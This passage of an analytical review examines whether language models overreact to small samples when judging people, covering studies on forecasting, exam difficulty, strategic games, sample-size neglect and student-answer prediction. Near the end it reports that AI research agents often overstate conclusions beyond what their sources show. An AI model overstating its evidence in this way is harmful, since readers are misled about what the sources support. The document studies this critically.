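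Gao and colleagues deliberately asked the model for changes because people seem to start from the latest value and adjust it. This makes the model's task more like the process they think people follow, but it may also cause some of the overreaction they were trying to measure. People overreacted when they forecast values rather than changes, by marking points on a chart, so a model that overreacted only when asked for changes would have a different problem from the one people have.

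None of these models is among the recent ones that weighed coin tosses almost correctly. Estimating persistence is also harder than counting heads, because the forecaster has to compare each value with the one before it. A model that writes out its counts for a coin may not do the corresponding calculation for a series.

### Stock returns

The evidence of overreaction is clearer when models forecast share prices. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the past twelve monthly returns of S&P 500 companies and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They left out names and dates so the model couldn't recall what had happened. The test covered 2016 to 2024 and produced 51,724 forecasts.

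If a company's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, Qwen's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher. The same difference in the month before that added 1.1 points, and in earlier months it added much less. Actual returns were about half a point lower in the month after a return that was 10 points higher. Qwen's forecasts did not help in picking shares, because the companies with higher forecasts did slightly worse than the others on average.

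Random noise can't explain this result, because the regression compares forecasts directly with past returns, and noise would not make the forecasts rise and fall with the latest return. After allowing for differences between companies and between months, past returns explained about 63% of the remaining variation in the forecasts.

People make the same kind of error. Gao and colleagues describe a study by Da, Huang and Jin of an online contest in which people ranked shares by their expected return over the next week. The participants favoured shares that had recently done well, and gave the most recent returns the most weight. Chen, Green, Gulen and Zhou later gave ChatGPT-4 the ranking task and found the same pattern.

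Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from financial journalism, analysts' reports and investors' forums, where writers often assume that recent trends will continue. If so, the habit is partly a wrong prior about shares, and the same model might not overreact to figures on subjects where its training text contains fewer such predictions. Sports reporting, with its stories of turnarounds and players in form, could well teach models a similar habit about people, but a study of share prices can't show whether it does.

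### Single forecasts and group averages

Individuals can overreact while the average of their forecasts underreacts. Duffy and colleagues showed this in another part of their experiment, where each student received a private hint about the current value before forecasting it. The hint was the true value plus random noise as large as the shocks in the series. Each student's forecast should therefore have been halfway between the hint and the forecast implied by the rule.

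Individually, the students revised their forecasts too much, and the slope of their errors on their revisions was about −0.31 whether ρ was 0 or 0.6. But the group's median forecast moved too little. For example, if the true value is 6 points above the forecast implied by the rule, the average hint is also 6 points above it, because the noise in the hints cancels out across the group. If each student should move 50% of the way to their hint but moves 70%, the average forecast rises by 4.2 points and is still 1.8 points too low.

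Comparing one model's answers with a crowd's average answer could therefore make the model seem to overreact more than people do, even if it reacts exactly as each person does. Duffy and colleagues found no such difference between individual and group forecasts in the conditions without private hints.

Averaging a model's forecasts across several slightly different wordings of the same series can also help separate noise from overreaction. Random errors should tend to cancel out, while a consistent tendency to follow the latest value would remain.

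### Instructions and further training

Gao and colleagues tried three ways to correct Qwen's forecasts. The first was to tell the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor". The second was to explain in a short paragraph that people often assume recent trends will continue, and to tell the model to avoid this. The third was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired answers. The table shows the slopes in the experiment with artificial series.

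| Persistence | No correction | "Rational investor" | Warning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

The "rational investor" instruction barely changed the slopes. With shares, it slightly increased the weight of the latest return, from 0.394 to 0.430. According to Gao and colleagues, Chen's team also found that similar instructions had a negligible effect.

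The warning worked better, cutting the weight of the latest return to 0.234. It roughly halved the slope for the most persistent series but barely changed it when ρ was 0. A forecaster needs the reverse, because the latest value is least informative when ρ is 0. The warning also mentions "the possibility of reversion", but a random walk has no tendency to return to its average. A model that forecast reversion would underreact to the latest value, which pushes the slope upwards. Part of the apparent improvement for the random walk may therefore be underreaction offsetting the original overreaction.

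Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the correct forecasts for 128 new series at each level of persistence. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, typically less than 1% of the total. Training for the whole project cost a few hundred dollars. On series the model had not seen in training, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero.

The forecasts for the next value became much better. When ρ was 0, their standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 4.0, and the ideal was close to zero. When ρ was 0.6, it fell from 24.9 to 14.8, close to the 15 that correct forecasts would have.

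The forecasts two steps ahead improved much less. With a ρ of 0 they should have stayed close to zero, but they averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 12. These remaining errors make the slope look better because they add a lot of variation to the revisions that is largely unrelated to the errors in the second forecast, which pulls the slope towards zero. If the forecasts two steps ahead had become as steady as those one step ahead, the slope could have been close to −0.5 again, even though the forecasts would have been better.

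For shares, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. In the later test period, this changed the weight of the latest return in the model's forecasts from 0.394 to −0.120. The model no longer predicted that recent gains would continue, but it now predicted a reversal about two and a half times as strong as the actual one. Its average forecast also became far too high, rising from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%.

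Gao and colleagues argue that overreaction must be stored in the model's parameters because further training removed it and instructions did not. But they tried only two instructions, and some models, including Qwen3-32B, largely stopped overreacting to coin tosses once they wrote out the counts. Fine-tuning also had the advantage of giving the model thousands of correct answers to the same task the researchers then tested it on. The two tasks needed separate training, so the results give no reason to expect a model corrected on one to be more careful with a new employee's first five results.

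## What language models assume about human ability

In the earlier examples, a judge could start from the firm's average success rate of 70%. A language model often has no such figure, so its prior comes from what it learned about human ability in training. If that prior is wrong, the model may seem to overreact to a small sample even when it weighs the sample correctly.

### Which exam questions students find hard

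Exam boards usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to estimate difficulty from only the question and its correct answer. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the SAT, a US college admissions test. The table shows how well the models' difficulty rankings matched the real ones (1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation) and how many questions at least nine in ten of the models could solve.

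| Exam | Average correlation with real difficulty | Best model's correlation | Questions nearly all models solved | Nearly all models solved, among the third hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.56 | 55% | 32% |

More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four exams and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

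The last two columns suggest one reason. On the medical exam, nearly all models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest, almost the same as the share for the whole exam. A model that gets so few questions wrong can't learn much from its own mistakes about what students find difficult. The models' difficulty ratings also seemed to reflect those mistakes only slightly. On average, a model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

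The more advanced models also rated the questions as too easy, so they overestimated the students. The correlations don't reflect this error because they depend only on the order of the questions. A model that put every success rate 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation, but it would be a poor guide to how well a newcomer is likely to do.

Li, Chen and colleagues also criticise the models' estimates for being bunched too closely together, but this may not be a mistake. Estimates that correlate only about 0.34 with the real difficulties should vary only about a third as much as those difficulties do, for the same reason that the Israeli officers' predictions should have varied less than the real grades. The low correlation would not justify the models' tendency to rate questions as too easy.

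The researchers then told the models to answer as a weak, average or strong student. This usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 solved 92.4% of the SAT maths questions normally and 91.4% as a weak student, while GPT-4o did slightly better than usual on the medical exam as a weak student. The instructions included little detail about weak students and no examples of real mistakes, which might have helped.

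Averaging each model's difficulty estimates across roles raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out, since the models barely changed their behaviour to fit the roles.

### Simulated classrooms

Less capable models can be better at imitating pupils. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 maths questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They had open models simulate a class answering each question, with 25% of its pupils "below basic", 35% "basic", 25% "proficient" and 15% "advanced". They used the share of simulated pupils who answered correctly to estimate the share of real pupils who would.

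The correlations with real success rates reached 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. Asking models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed worked poorly. Giving the simulated pupils varied first names produced better results than giving them ID numbers, though it isn't clear why.

Gemma-2-9B solved only 72% of the questions, yet its predictions of their difficulty had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 with their actual difficulty. Llama-3-8B solved 81% but had correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker maths predict difficulty better, because strong models struggle to make realistic mistakes. But Qwen3-4B solved 93% and still predicted difficulty better than Llama, with correlations of about 0.6, so mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation.

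The researchers also chose the mix of abilities to resemble the one the national assessment usually finds, so the models didn't have to guess how many pupils were weak. A high correlation again shows only that the simulated classes tended to struggle with the same questions as real pupils, not that they got the right number correct.

### Comparing questions in pairs

Another approach does not require estimating the students' ability. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) returned to the medical licensing questions and added 528 from an exam for physician assistants. Six open models rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100. They also chose the harder question from each of many pairs, seeing every pair in both orders. A statistical model then turned about 40 comparisons per question into a single ranking.

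The comparisons gave better rankings than the ratings. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation with real difficulty rose from 0.35 to 0.42 on the licensing exam and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the other exam. Xiong and colleagues point out that rating a question requires some idea of who is taking the exam, and their instructions gave the models little information about the test takers and no questions of known difficulty for reference. A model needs to know much less to compare two questions.

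Combining the comparisons with other information, such as how confidently various models answered each question, raised the correlations to 0.447 and 0.494. Claude Opus 5 did about as well (0.443 and 0.488) when the researchers simply asked it for ratings. That is higher than GPT-5's 0.36 on the licensing exam, but the instructions differed and this test used only 201 of the 667 questions.

However, a manager can't get a prior for judging a newcomer from comparisons of task difficulty. They can know that one task is harder than another without knowing whether most people succeed at either.

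### How long people take

The time a task takes has a natural scale, and researchers can give a model reference examples on it. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro a description of a task, along with reference points covering the expected range of difficulty, and asked each model to estimate how many minutes a human expert would need.

On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges from hacking competitions, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, their estimates varied too little. People had sorted the problems into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the models' estimates barely differed between the longer bands.

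The models overestimated students but underestimated the speed of security experts. The second error may arise partly because the recorded time for a Cybench task is how long it took until someone first solved it in the competition. A model that estimates the time for a typical expert should give a longer one.

The paper's own method, also called BRIDGE, did much better without reading the tasks. It estimates a task's difficulty from which AI models fail it, then converts that difficulty into minutes using 170 other tasks with known human times. For Cybench tasks that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the actual time. Far fewer of GPT-5.2's and Gemini's estimates were that close.

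Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the exam results, where models' failures revealed little about students' difficulties. The tasks used to calibrate BRIDGE ranged from single computer actions to long research projects, and models failed at many of them. Exam questions vary much less, and recent models get most of them right.

A model that overestimates how long a task usually takes would misjudge individual workers. Suppose a task takes people an hour on average and a model estimates two. A newcomer who finishes the first three tasks in an hour each is working at an ordinary pace, but the model will rate them as unusually fast.

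### The beauty contest

Games can reveal how well a player expects other people to reason. In the game economists call a beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others all work this out and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0. A low number can therefore mean that a player expects the others to think many steps ahead.

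Most people don't go far. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these experiments with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts described the kind of people the models were supposedly playing against, and the models generally chose lower numbers than the original participants had. The researchers conclude that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

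But the models may simply have learned that low numbers are the clever answer to this famous game. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one player chooses 20 and the other 50, the average is 35 and the target is about 23. Choosing 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the opponent is like, but none of the models recognised this. (Most people miss it too. In an earlier experiment, 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.)

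*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite result: models reasoned zero to one steps ahead, fewer than people in earlier studies. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people choose lower numbers against language models than against other humans.

Newer models don't necessarily play more like people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' opening choices with those of real players by measuring how far, on average, the models' numbers would have to move to match the human ones. The distance was 19 points for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra it was exactly 35.5, which is what we would expect if both models always chose 0 and people chose 35.5 on average.

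Choosing 0 is a poor way to beat real people. When the models played to win against recorded human choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4.1 did best, each winning 17% of their games. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%.

### Models that expect people to be too alike

In Huang and colleagues' study of nine tasks, including games and personality surveys, the leading general-purpose models' answers had only 53% to 70% of the spread of people's answers. A judge who underestimates how much people differ will react too little to any one person's results.

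For example, if a model assumed that success rates among the firm's workers had a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 10, it would lower its estimate only to 68% after 2 successes in 5, when the correct figure is 64%. It would seem to underreact, even though it had used the five results correctly.

But the models may contain more information about how people differ than their imitations show. When Huang and colleagues prompted them to describe the whole range of human answers at once, most general-purpose models were more accurate than when they imitated people one at a time.

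### Expecting people to choose rationally

Models also expect people to make better decisions than people actually do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, had models predict which of two gambles people would choose. For example, someone might choose between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $5 on average, but many people would take the $4.

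The researchers compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the option worth more on average, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices.

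Written reasoning helped models weigh coin tosses, but when they predict people's choices, it leads them to work out the best choice and assume people will make it. They also tend to give the same answer every time, as if everyone would choose alike. For GPT-4 Turbo, written reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but increased the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160.

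People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, Liu, Geng and colleagues compared what people and models inferred about someone's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. A model can therefore agree with a human judge and still be wrong about human behaviour, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The experiment tested models from 2024, and choosing between gambles isn't a test of skill. Someone who expects people to calculate perfectly might also underestimate how often they make mistakes at work, but the experiment doesn't show this.

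### How a wrong prior disguises the weight on data

Suppose a model puts the average success rate of workers in the firm at 90%, when it is really 70%. The model correctly gives this estimate a weight of 20 observations. After a newcomer succeeds in 2 of 5 tries, it estimates the newcomer's success rate as (18 + 2) / 25, or 80%.

The model gave the five results exactly the right weight, but its estimate fell by 10 points, while a judge with the correct prior would have lowered theirs by only 6. Someone could wrongly conclude that the model overreacted by looking at the size of the change, or that it underreacted by comparing its final estimate with the correct 64%.

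The table compares this model with three other judges.

| Starting estimate | Weight of starting estimate | After 2 successes in 5 | After 4 successes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 20 (correct) | 64% | 72% |
| 90% | 20 (correct) | 80% | 88% |
| 70% (correct) | 5 | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 5 | 65% | 85% |

The judge in the last row gives the newcomer's results too much weight, but comes within a point of the correct answer after 2 successes in 5 because the few failures correct most of the error in the prior. The extra weight also helps across all the newcomers the firm might hire. A judge who starts at 90% will typically be about 16 points from the correct estimate if the prior has a weight of 20, and about 12 points away if it has a weight of 5.

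Giving a doubtful prior less weight can also be a deliberate and sensible choice. A model that has never seen the firm's records should be unsure whether the average is 90%, so it has good reason to revise its estimate quickly.

After a newcomer succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts, a judge with the correct prior raises their estimate slightly, while both judges who started at 90% lower theirs. An onlooker who didn't know the starting estimates might think those two judges were penalizing the newcomer for a good result.

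The difference between the last two columns shows how much weight each judge gives the results, whatever their starting estimate. Two more successes raise the estimate by 8 points with a prior weight of 20 and by 20 points with a prior weight of 5.

The judge in the last row is nearly right about the weaker newcomer only because the two errors offset each other. Correcting just one of them would make the estimate worse. Warning the judge not to read too much into five tries could raise the estimate from 65% to 80%, and correcting only the prior would lower it to 55%.

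## What language models infer from a few observations of people

A language model should usually draw weaker conclusions about people in general from the behavior of 43 people than from the behavior of 10,000. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B do this. Their experiment concerns attitudes to risk, not task performance, but it is one of the few that vary only the number of people a model reads about.

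### Forty-three people or ten thousand

The models read about a made-up experiment in which people could accept or refuse six gambles on the toss of a fair coin. Every gamble paid $6 for tails, while the loss for heads rose from $2 in the first gamble to $7 in the sixth. In one version, people were loss averse, meaning a loss mattered more to them than an equal gain. Only about 40% accepted the gamble with a $5 loss, although it is worth 50 cents on average. In the other version, people were gain seeking, and about 80% accepted that gamble. Half the prompts described the experiment as "very large (10,583 people)" and the other half as "very small (43 people)".

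Each model then accepted or refused the same six gambles itself, in 100 separate conversations for each version and sample size. Yechiam and Tarabeih converted the choices into a loss-aversion score, which is the weight given to a loss divided by the weight given to an equal gain, so a score of 1 means the two count equally.

| Model | People in the story | Score after 10,583 people | Score after 43 people |
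|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Loss averse | 1.257 | 1.218 |
| GPT-4o | Gain seeking | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Loss averse | 1.742 | 1.742 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Gain seeking | 0.940 | 0.929 |

The reported behaviour clearly changed the models' choices, but the sample size had no significant effect on those choices (p = .50) or on how closely the models followed the reported behaviour (p = .75). Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy people without any statistical reasoning about how reliable the sample is.

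They may be right, but Qwen's scores suggest that it probably did whatever most people in the story did, which would also explain why sample size made no difference. By their method, someone who accepts a $3 loss but refuses a $4 loss scores 1.75, and someone who accepts a $6 loss but refuses a $7 loss scores 0.93. Qwen averaged almost exactly 1.75 in the loss-averse story, where half of the people accepted the $3 loss and 55% refused the $4 loss. It averaged almost exactly 0.93 in the gain-seeking story, where most people accepted the $6 loss and refused the $7 loss.

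Sample size doesn't matter to someone following that rule. If 55% of a sample refuse a gamble, the best guess is that most people would refuse it, whether the sample contains 43 people or 10,583. With 43 people, someone with no prior view should put the chance that this guess is wrong at roughly one in four. But the models couldn't express that doubt by choosing to accept or refuse. To show it, they would have had to estimate the share of all people who would refuse.

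### What three people would have shown

The smaller sample was also not very small. If 60% of 43 people do something, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the sample already gives a fair idea of the true rate. (With 10,583 people, the standard error is about half a point.)

How differently a careful judge should treat the two samples depends on how much the judge knew beforehand. By the weighted average from earlier, an estimate should move this far toward the rate in the sample:

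| Weight of the prior | 3 people | 43 people | 10,583 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 38% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 people | 13% | 68% | 100% |
| 500 people | 1% | 8% | 95% |

A careful judge with a weak prior would react almost as strongly to 43 people as to 10,583, and GPT-4o's results are compatible with this. Its scores after the two stories differed by 0.185 with the large sample and 0.146 with the small one, which is 79% as much. A judge whose prior carried as much weight as observations of 11 or 12 people would show the same ratio. However, the gap between the large-sample and small-sample results may well be due to chance, and Qwen's scores differed by about 0.8 with both samples.

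A sample of three people would have been a much more revealing test. Even a judge with a weak prior should move less than half as far after seeing three people as after seeing 10,583. A model that gave estimates instead of choices, and moved them just as far in both cases, would clearly be neglecting sample size.

The models may, however, have had good reason for a strong prior, since psychologists and economists have studied loss aversion for decades. If this research should count as much as data from 500 people, the sample of 43 should barely matter and the sample of 10,583 should matter a great deal, so the models did neglect sample size. But researchers disagree about what the prior should be. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih used three reviews of the research, which put people's average score at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o scored 1.79 after reading the abstract of the review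 with the highest figure and 1.04 after reading the abstract of the review with the lowest. The prompt told it to use only the information provided, so it was partly following instructions.

The influence of the reported behaviour also depends on how the gambles are presented. When GPT-4o answered about all the gambles together instead of one at a time, the story affected its choices only where the gain and the loss were equal, so that accepting and refusing were worth the same on average.

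Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test people on the stories, and people might have ignored the sample size too. They also did not include a matching story about something other than people, such as the failures of 43 machines.

### Choices that reveal almost nothing

Another of their experiments gives a better hint of overreaction, because its evidence should hardly have changed anyone's mind. The models read that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had exactly the same value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who values the currencies equally will choose the larger amount, so these choices are almost no evidence of which currency people like.

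GPT-4o nevertheless inferred in every conversation that people preferred the currency they had chosen. Both models also became more likely to choose a guaranteed payment in that currency for themselves over a gamble that could pay out in either currency. The effect was about as strong as in a version where people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which does reveal a preference. In both versions, the effect weakened when the guaranteed payment was worth less than the gamble.

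In Grether's terms, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, but the models responded as if it were much larger. However, the prompt also included the statement that "people tend to treat them differently", just before the list of choices. A reader who trusts that statement will conclude that people prefer one currency, and the choices are the only clue to which one they prefer. The models may therefore have made a reasonable guess from a misleading prompt, and people might well have guessed the same.

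### Summaries of research

Anyone who summarises a scientific study of a limited group of people must decide how far the results apply to others. "Patients who took the drug had fewer heart attacks" describes a sample, while "the drug reduces heart attacks" is a claim about patients in general. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined how often language models turn the first kind of statement into the second.

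They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They classed a conclusion as broad if it referred to a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, and how many of some models' summaries of them did. One prompt only asked for a summary, and another also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

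| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy had the opposite effect on every model except the Claude models. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contained broad conclusions twice as often.

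Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with people using 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, whose readers are also experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, that odds ratio would imply 55% for the models, which is 2.75 times the experts' share. The ratio varied from about 2 in one test of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek.

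These models worded conclusions more broadly than the experts did, but they may not have overreacted to small samples. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broad wording. They counted a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as overgeneralising whether the trial had ten patients or 10,000, though a trial of 10,000 may well justify "reduces". Some models may prefer the present tense. Experts writing for other experts are also a demanding comparison, and press officers might have exaggerated more.

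In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how widely 18 one-sentence research conclusions applied. The five-point scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Psychologists rated conclusions worded as general claims 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher. Putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Relative to laypeople's ratings, the models' ratings moved 0.2 to 0.3 points the other way, as if the models had not treated the past tense as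 a sign that the result might apply only to the sample.

However, the sentences did not include the number of people each study had observed. The models may have extended the results further because they assumed the studies were large, which would be a reasonable assumption about conclusions from leading journals.

The researchers also asked people and models how best to report a finding. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose a plain general claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain claim 52% of the time, often because the claim was confident and direct, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people. A preference for confident wording could therefore explain some of the broad summaries, even if a model weighs the evidence correctly.

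Newer systems still overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined long reports that AI systems wrote from many documents. An automated procedure searched each report's sources for evidence for and against its main conclusions, then scored how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's, 60% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

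The Claude models had been the most faithful in the 2025 study, so a model's ranking may depend on the task and the measure. Singha Roy and colleagues' measure penalises conclusions that hide a disagreement between sources, as well as those that generalise from small samples. It also has no human benchmark, and people who write long reports from dozens of documents probably overstate some conclusions too.

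### Base rates and stereotypes

A model might also rely too heavily on someone's first few results if its training discourages it from judging people by their group. The experiments in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* suggest that models apply a norm against doing so when they judge what other people say.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was about 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. Both models therefore used what they had learned about gender and these professions.

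In another experiment, each model made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. Later in the same conversation, it read about a "Person X", who had heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this statement was, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every question and Claude's was 1. People who did the same tasks in a 2019 study by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji gave median ratings of 3 to 4.

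The researchers call this hypocrisy, but the models' disagreement with Person X was reasonable, because they almost always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If only doctors perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. In one of the pilot studies, the models always rated the two equally likely to be doctors, which follows from that estimate. People gave the same answer 93% of the time, although they tended to think that some nurses perform surgery.

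That excuse is weaker for other versions. In one, Person X said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had. Many people who carve a pig are not butchers, so the base rate matters. Person X made similar claims about firefighters and construction workers. People criticized these claims less than the one about doctors, but both models' responses condemned all three.

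In a game with imaginary money, Claude gave Person X nothing if X thought the man was more likely than the woman to be a doctor, and 15 cents if X thought they were equally likely. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount in both cases.

A norm of this kind could make a model overreact to results from people but not from machines. In the firm from the earlier examples, the correct estimate after 2 successes in 5 was 64%. A model that avoided judging the newcomer by the group, and so gave the firm's average the weight of 2 observations instead of 20, would estimate 49%. The norm would give the model no reason to disregard the average failure rate of a type of machine.

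The models' numerical estimates show little sign of this, though. When the researchers asked for percentages, both models used gender and gave the man a higher initial chance of being the pilot than people did. The norm also seems to concern sensitive categories such as gender, and nobody is likely to object to saying that most of a firm's workers succeed at a task. If models do discount base rates for people, they probably do so mainly when the base rate describes a sex or an ethnic group. An employer may even want this, and accept some loss of accuracy to treat applicants alike.

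### Predicting a student's next answer

Researchers can test predictions of real human performance against the millions of student answers that online learning platforms have recorded. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) gave language models 10 to 49 of a student's earlier answers and asked whether the student would get the next question right, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply.

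Students answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been right equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only matched this accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B was right 64.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 58.6%. Small specialised programs trained on half a million answers by other students reached about 72% to 73%.

Overreaction could make a model do worse than always predicting "yes". Suppose students get two thirds of questions right on average, and this average should count as much as 10 observations of a student. A student who gets 4 of the first 10 questions right then has an estimated success rate of 53%, so "yes" is still the better prediction. A model that used only those 10 answers would estimate 40% and predict "no".

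But a model that wrongly expected most students to fail would also say "no" too often. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the models did not account for students usually answering correctly, which would be an error in the prior. The percentages are consistent with either error. The models were also small, came from earlier generations, and had no opportunity to reason in writing.

Larger models can err in the opposite direction. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested how well four open models predicted whether 500 students would answer maths questions correctly, starting after each student had answered 50. Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted 85% of the right answers but only 13% of the wrong ones. It would have done about as well by predicting success 86% of the time without looking at the student's record. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 56% of the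 time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Seeing 400 earlier answers instead of 50 made almost no difference to any of the models.

The way the researchers chose the questions could explain much of why the models seemed not to use the students' records. From every ten consecutive questions, they took the first one the student got right and the first one the student got wrong. Strong and weak students therefore contributed similar numbers of right and wrong answers, so even a perfect estimate of each student's overall ability would hardly have helped predict those answers. The selection also lowered the success rate from 61.5% to 51.3%, so predictions based on students' usual success rate would have looked too optimistic.

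*Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring overreaction because it tracked how estimates changed after each answer. Even after further training on other students' answers, Llama 3 8B made more errors than a specialised program early in a student's record. Its estimates also sometimes moved in the wrong direction, for example falling after a correct answer. This is different from overreaction, in which estimates move too far in the right direction.

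The researchers also calculated the average change in an estimate from one attempt at a skill to the next. They treat small, steady changes as a good sign, but a model whose estimates barely move may be underreacting. Their main measure of accuracy was 0.69 for the original language model, 0.77 after the further training and 0.83 for the specialised program. This measure depends only on the order of a model's estimates, so it can't reveal overreaction.

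Language models may still be useful when a student has answered only a few questions, because their training data includes information about the subject. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) mentions earlier work on using them to compensate when a platform has little data about a student. A model that overreacts to a few answers can still be helpful if what it learned in training improves its predictions more than the overreaction harms them.

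None of these studies compares a model's estimate after two or five answers with the estimate those answers justify. It is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison for workers or athletes.

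## What a fair test of both comparisons requires

The claim that language models overreact more about human performance is ambiguous. It may mean that models overreact more than people do to the same worker's results, or that models overreact more to a worker's results than to a machine's. It may also mean that whether the results come from a worker or a machine affects models more than people. To test this last claim, researchers need people and models to judge both workers and machines.

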